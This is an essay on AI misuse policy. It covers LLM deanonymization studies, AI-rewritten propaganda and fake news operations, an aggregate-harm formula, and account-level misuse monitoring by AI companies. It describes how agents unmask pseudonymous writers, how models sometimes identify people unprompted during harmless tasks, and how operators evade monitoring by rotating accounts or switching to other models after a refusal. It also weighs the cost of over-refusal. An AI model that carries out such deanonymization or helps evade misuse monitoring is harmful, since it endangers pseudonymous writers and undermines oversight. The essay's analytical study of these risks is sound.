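In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' ability to read, summarise, search and compare is enough to identify people. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent then used the summary to search the web for the person.

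The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

In three further tests, the models had to match two sets of profiles without web search. This let the researchers compare the models with a method adapted from the Netflix work. The table gives each system's recall when it answers only if it is confident enough to be right 99% of the time.

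| Matching task | Candidates | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| A Reddit user's comments in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| A Reddit user's earlier and later comments, a year apart | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

The film task was hard because the two halves of a user's comments shared only 2.5 film titles on average. With the required precision lowered to 90%, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more.

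The older method looks so weak partly because it was built for tables. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) returned to the Netflix data, where AI agents identified 79.2% of people in the hardest setting, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. This lead is much smaller than in the newer tests, so most of the models' advantage in those tests probably comes from reading ordinary writing. The models also have to reason about what they read. On the LinkedIn task, picking the most similar profile found only 4.4% of people, but having a model compare the best candidates in detail raised the figure to 45.1%.

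No human investigators took part. Lermen and colleagues say the agent did in minutes what could take a person hours, and they think it used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. If so, the agent mainly saves a skilled investigator time, but it lets someone without the skill do something they probably couldn't do before.

The researchers justified publishing the paper by saying that the capabilities were already widely available, so the benefits outweighed the marginal risks. But they evidently thought that public material could be harmful in some forms. They withheld their code and processed data, although the profiles in the data were public, because releasing the code would make a similar attack trivial.

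### Who is still obscure

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are easier to identify than people trying to hide. They also tested the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. They chose 33 in which scientists talked about their past research, and judged that the agent had identified nine of the scientists. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in the collection, which also covers people in other jobs, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Their best systems named the person in about 48% of 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages.

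Precision also depends on how many of the people searched for have a match among the candidates. In the matching tests above, everyone did. Suppose a system finds half of the people who have a match and wrongly names somebody for 1% of those who don't. Among 10,000 accounts of which 5,000 have a match, it names 2,500 people correctly and 50 wrongly, a precision of 98%. If only 100 accounts have a match, it names 50 people correctly and 99 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its identifications are wrong. A careful user can accept only matches above a higher confidence threshold, though a harasser may not. Lermen and colleagues estimate that with such a threshold their models could still find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

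Newer models can sometimes identify who wrote a text without any search. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts and asked who wrote them. It named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 reviews that were written for a 2020 machine learning conference and never made public, and gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. But another model, Claude Opus 5.5, was given 91 short stories and never identified a writer it did not already know of.

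Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. That seems right for people who write a lot online and have public careers, but for now it seems too broad for people who do neither.

### A neighbour, a journalist and a state agency

Suppose a woman writes about her divorce on a forum under a pseudonym. Over three years she also mentions ten ordinary, unrelated facts, such as her line of work, her children's ages and a half-marathon. Each is true of one person in ten.

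The more people a reader has to choose between, the more facts the reader needs to identify the writer. Suppose each fact fits one person in ten. A neighbour who wonders whether the writer lives on his street of 200 people can expect only 0.2 other people to fit three facts (200 × 0.1³). A journalist who knows only that the writer lives in a city of two million needs seven facts to get the same result (2,000,000 × 0.1⁷ = 0.2).

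The neighbour also knows most of these facts about her already. The U.S. Supreme Court had recognised this problem in an earlier case about Air Force cadets, whose academy posted summaries of disciplinary cases on 40 notice boards, usually without names. A former classmate might still recognise a cadet from a summary, even though a stranger could not. The neighbour is unlikely to read three years of posts on a divorce forum, which protects the woman. But if he pastes them into a model and asks for a summary of the writer's life, he may recognise her from the first paragraph. The summary would contain no name or address, so a rule like OpenAI's against giving out private details might not stop it.

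The journalist knows how to search records and can pay for databases, but has limited time. An editor might allow a week to find out whether a senator runs a secret account, but would not allow a day to look into a stranger's divorce. At a few dollars per attempt, the journalist no longer has to choose between them.

A state agency can compare the ten facts with records that other people can't get. In the Medico case, an appeals judge listed some of what federal agencies held: birth certificates, marriage licences, divorce decrees and data on millions of home mortgages. Once somebody has extracted the facts from a woman's posts, an agency that can search such files together may not need a model to identify her. Law and staffing limit the agency more than lack of information does. A model therefore adds little if the agency is already investigating her, but much more if it wants to identify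 everyone on the forum. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use the technique against dissidents and journalists.

### What a model can tell about who is asking

All three could paste in the same posts and send the same question, and nothing in the message would show which of them had sent it. Agencies face a similar difficulty under the Freedom of Information Act, because the requester's identity generally doesn't affect what they must release. Stevens noted that the press had the same rights to Medico's file as a neighbour or a prospective employer, so if CBS could have it, they could too.

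Under other laws, access does depend on the requester's purpose. In 1999 the Supreme Court rejected a facial challenge to a California law that limited the release of arrestees' addresses to private investigators and to people with purposes such as journalism or scholarship. Such a limit can work if an official checks the request and lying has consequences, but a chatbot user can usually claim to be anyone.

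A user who claims to be a journalist may even be more likely than the average user to be a stalker. Suppose that of 100 people who ask a model to name a pseudonymous writer, 20 are journalists, 10 are stalkers and 70 are just curious. All the journalists and half the stalkers say they are journalists, and none of the curious do. Five of the 25 people who claim to be journalists are then stalkers, or 20%, compared with 10% of the whole group.

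The rest of the conversation can be more informative. A man who says the writer is his ex-wife and asks where she takes the children has revealed a lot about his purpose. But a careful stalker would leave those details out, so a request that sounds innocent is only weak evidence that the person means no harm.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* reports that agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks, without anyone asking them to. Wen and Li found that models identified 75.1% of a sample of interviews without privacy instructions and 21.6% with them. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it during its search, so anyone who can read the search results can find it there.

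### Legitimate uses

The Medico request was a legitimate use, since the reporters wanted to know about an officer of a company with defence contracts. Employers and landlords check records too, and title companies use Wisconsin's court site. A woman may want to know what her posts reveal before her former husband finds them. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers test a dataset in the same way before releasing it.

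A model can help with nearly all of these without unmasking a stranger, because the user starts with a known person or with their own text. Identifying someone else who writes under a pseudonym is harder to justify. It may be justified when the writer is threatening to kill someone, or is an official secretly attacking critics, but a model often has only the user's word for that.

### Did the writers accept the risk?

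Many people think, fairly, that someone who posts in public can't complain when somebody reads a single post. But someone who wrote under a pseudonym in 2015 accepted the risk that existed then, that a person with time and skill might investigate her. She had no chance to consider the risk that a program would do the same work for a few dollars.

She may not have chosen to publish all the facts either. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse points out that people usually have no choice about giving information to courts and agencies, and that statements by victims and witnesses become part of the public file in criminal cases. The conference reviewers in the study by Desai and colleagues had not posted their reviews. Their other writing probably exposed them, much of it published under their own names, as academics' work has to be. Deleting that writing now would not remove it from existing models.

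The claim becomes more reasonable for posts that people write after learning what models can do. Even then, it is about who deserves blame. A writer's consent to the risk does not reduce the help a model gives a stalker. Accepting the risk is also much easier for someone who argues about films than for an abuse survivor or a whistleblower, who may have to choose between being identified and saying nothing.

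## Small help at large scale

A model that can unmask a stranger or write an exploit for a few dollars is most useful to someone who wants to do this thousands of times. The already-available argument is usually about a single answer, which may add "almost nothing." But one operator can ask for ten thousand answers, and a popular chatbot answers millions of people. DCWeekly, a propaganda website with ties to Russia, allows a rare before-and-after comparison because its operators republished other people's articles for months before they started using a language model to rewrite them.

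### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly looked like an American news site, with a professional template and invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. It had helped spread more than a dozen made-up stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts. Most of the site's articles, though, were real news taken from elsewhere, which probably helped make the made-up stories believable.

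Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, they could trace every story to a handful of other sites, largely RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. The operators had copied the text word for word, sometimes replacing the name of the source. From that date, searches for sentences from the articles found no matches, but many stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article published elsewhere on the same day. One story from 20 September included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

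Other slips revealed the operators' instructions. The model left notes in some articles explaining that it had taken a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government, or had favoured Republicans. It had also scored source articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which to use.

After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before. This comparison leaves out the two months just before the switch, when the operators had slowed down, because using those months would have exaggerated the increase. Wack and colleagues don't know what either method cost, and they can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. Copying and pasting is already quick, so the increase probably came from automating the whole process rather than from the rewriting.

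The evidence on the range of topics is less direct. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that mixture, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i*. Entropy is zero for an article about one topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site could cover all 28 topics and still score zero if each article kept to one.

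The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range. Before September, the operators needed articles that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could take a Fox News report, or a Russian one that needed translating, and have the model add the slant.

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and recruited 880 American adults to read and rate them. Both sets made people agree more with the articles' main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the site about equally credible either way. The operators had apparently increased their output without making the average article noticeably less convincing.

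However, the participants read the articles because a survey asked them to. The study could not show how many people visited DCWeekly, what they read there or whether it changed their minds, and a 2.4-fold increase in articles does not necessarily mean an equal increase in readers. The operators clearly gained volume, a wider choice of sources and text that a simple search could not trace, all from material that was already public.

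Some operators still copy content without rewriting it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose website carried academic articles, some under the wrong author's name. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the site, and they seem to have thought copied articles were good enough as background content.

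### Rewriting and translation for profit

A French advertising agency, LKM Company, took the DCWeekly method much further. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the agency used a single Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some articles were original, and others were real journalism rewritten with a new political slant. The agency sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying.

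Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports similarly poor results for two campaigns that probably originated in China. Companies may catch many such operations before they find an audience, so these cases don't prove the method can't work. The operations in Anthropic's report with the widest genuine reach published through state media, which already had an audience. A model's help is more useful to someone who already has everything else they need, such as an operation with an established outlet or the trained specialist who lacks only a translation.

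Translation was more central to a fraud described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Scammers, very likely in Cambodia, posed as American lawyers who could recover money people had lost in earlier scams. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. Judging by the messages, some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. A free translation program could have conveyed the meaning of most of these messages, but it would have been less useful for making the scammers sound like New York lawyers.

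### Adding up the harm

The aggregate risk of answering a certain kind of request is the total expected harm from all the answers, even if each adds little by itself:

expected extra harm = requests × share with harmful intent × added chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 10 million people each ask a model to translate or tidy up a certain kind of document. One in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, intends harm, and the model's help raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point. On average, this produces one extra success (10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.01 = 1). Someone reviewing the answers one at a time would see only a 1 in 10 million chance that any given answer leads to an extra success. But if each success kills ten people, answering all the requests leads to ten extra deaths on average.

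These inputs are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, since nobody knows what share of users mean harm. Because the inputs are multiplied together, modest errors in each also compound. If one in 20,000 users means harm and the help adds two percentage points to their chance of success, the expected number of extra successes is ten.

People and requests are also easy to confuse. A trial like Hong's measures how much a model helps a person who can consult it as often as they like, while a company's logs record individual messages. Suppose the 100 harmful requests in the example came from two people who sent 50 messages each. If the model's help adds one percentage point to each person's chance of success, the expected number of extra successes is 0.02, instead of the one expected if 100 different people had sent the requests.

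The formula suits a crowd in which each person asks once, but not LKM, which sent thousands of requests to carry out one plan. If each of its 8,913 articles were a separate attempt, and the model raised the chance of success by one percentage point, the formula would predict about 89 additional successes. But it is unclear what success would mean for one fake article that hardly anyone read. It makes more sense to compare the whole operation with what the same people could have done without a model.

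For such an operator, small help adds up mainly as saved labour. If Claude saved LKM ten minutes per article, it saved almost 1,500 hours, or about 37 weeks of full-time work. Ten minutes would hardly matter to a person who wanted one article rewritten, but without Claude, an agency would have had to pay somebody for those weeks and might not have taken the job.

### A thousand people with the same message

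In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and treat its reply more like a policy than a decision about one person (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

In one example, users ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and the few who mean harm gain little from it, so Claude can probably tell them what not to mix and why. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making such gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because that request is more clearly for something harmful.

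Anthropic lets the acceptable share of harmful users vary with the harm they could do. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others, and it may help with other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because they could do little damage. In the formula, a large harm per success makes up for a tiny share of harmful users.

Imagining 1,000 users can be misleading, though. If one user in 100,000 means harm, a random group of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including such a person, so a realistic picture of the group will probably include nobody dangerous. For severe harms, Claude has to imagine a much larger group. The exercise also assumes 1,000 different people, but 1,000 requests to give a news story a political slant could all come from one advertising agency.

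Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, gave a more general argument against ignoring tiny effects in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Each torturer then switches to pressing a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers had stopped doing wrong. In his view, an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if its effects alone are too small to notice.

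He reasoned similarly about small chances. An engineer can't ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a part will cause a nuclear catastrophe if many reactors each have many such parts, because a disaster would happen fairly soon.

Parfit's torturers closely resemble the five companies imagined earlier, each of which excuses its help by pointing to the other four. A single company with 10 million users has even less of an excuse, because it gives all the answers itself. But Parfit's argument does not apply where each answer adds exactly nothing, since 10 million times zero is still zero. A defender can therefore accept his argument and still maintain that a particular translation gives no uplift to anyone, but only if the translation adds nothing at all, rather than almost nothing.

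### Benefits add up too

Parfit's reasoning applies equally to small benefits. In the invented example, 9,999,900 of the 10 million users mean no harm. If each of them loses ten minutes to a refusal, they lose almost 1.7 million hours in total, or more than 800 years of full-time work. At $20 an hour, that is about $33 million. It would be absurd to refuse all 10 million users to prevent one $5,000 fraud, but easy to defend doing so to prevent an attack that kills a thousand people. Most of the disagreement in such a case will be about how much harm each success does and what share of users are harmful, and very little about whether the material was public.

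Some of the benefits come from protecting people against the same harms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's statement that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. That is encouraging, but the ratio doesn't measure money lost or saved. A scammer can send one good message to thousands of people, and many of those who ask a chatbot about a suspicious message may have been unlikely to pay anyway.

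The benefits of an answer should be measured against the same baseline as its harms. If a free program would translate the document equally well, refusing prevents little harm, but it also deprives honest users of little. These effects don't necessarily cancel out, because an honest user may not know about the program while a determined fraudster does, or the other way round.

### Attempts that succeed or fail together

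One attempt often affects the next, but the formula still gives the correct expected number of extra successes as long as the added chance is a correct average over all the attempts. The dependence between attempts does affect how the successes are spread out.

Suppose each of the 100 harmful users in the example has no chance of succeeding without the model and a 1% chance with it. If their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Now suppose the model gives them all the same correction to a faulty procedure. The correction has a 1% chance of being right, and they all succeed if it is right and fail otherwise. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but in the second there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a hundred. A hospital or a police force would prepare for these two situations very differently.

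Repeated attempts by one person make the average harder to estimate. Someone who has failed ten times for lack of laboratory skill will probably fail the eleventh time, so an average taken from first attempts is too high for later ones. It may be too low for someone who learns from each failure, especially with a model to explain what went wrong.

Propaganda has a similar problem, because all of an operator's posts may depend on the same few accounts for an audience. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had produced seven tweets with a single prompt. Six appeared on X, each on a different account. An account with over 600,000 followers posted one that got more than 150,000 views, while an account with 827 followers posted another that got 57. Both tweets came from the same batch, so audience size probably explains most of the difference in views. A hundred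 more tweets from the smaller account would mostly have reached the same few people.

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people become more inclined to believe a claim when they see it repeatedly. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting the same message word for word from many accounts. A model can reword each copy so that the posts appear to come from many people independently saying the same thing. An estimate of uplift based on a single post would leave out the effect of repetition.

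### What a company can see across an account

A company can look for patterns that a model answering one message would miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the company's approach as focusing on patterns of behaviour by people who misuse its models, rather than on isolated exchanges.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles belonged to invented people played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and according to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the charges were visible within any exchange. A reviewer reading one conversation would have seen some flirting,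 which many people legitimately ask chatbots for.

A Russian procurement manager used Claude to get round European trade controls. Most of the work was price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane.

Monitoring of this kind strengthens the case for letting models translate and rewrite freely. Askell and colleagues tell Claude that it need not behave like the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude have their own safeguards. A model can then help the honest users, who are the majority, while Anthropic looks for misuse, such as an account that translates messages for six fake law firms.

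A company can recognise a pattern only after it has given many answers. That may be acceptable for fake news articles, which do little damage individually, but it is too late if someone needs only a single corrected procedure. Operators also split their work across accounts. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Conversely, one account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller, so its history mixed the work of more than a dozen unrelated customers.

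Operators can also use other tools. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister, and the model refused. Later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned a great deal about the operation because the user came back. It would have learned much less if he had written his reports with one of the open-weight Chinese models the operation already ran on its own computers.

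Monitoring also reduces everyone else's privacy. To find patterns across months of use, a company has to keep and analyse conversations, including those of patients, lawyers and journalists protecting a source. Unlike a refusal, which affects only people who ask for something the model won't do, monitoring affects every user, and most will never know whether anyone looked at what they wrote.
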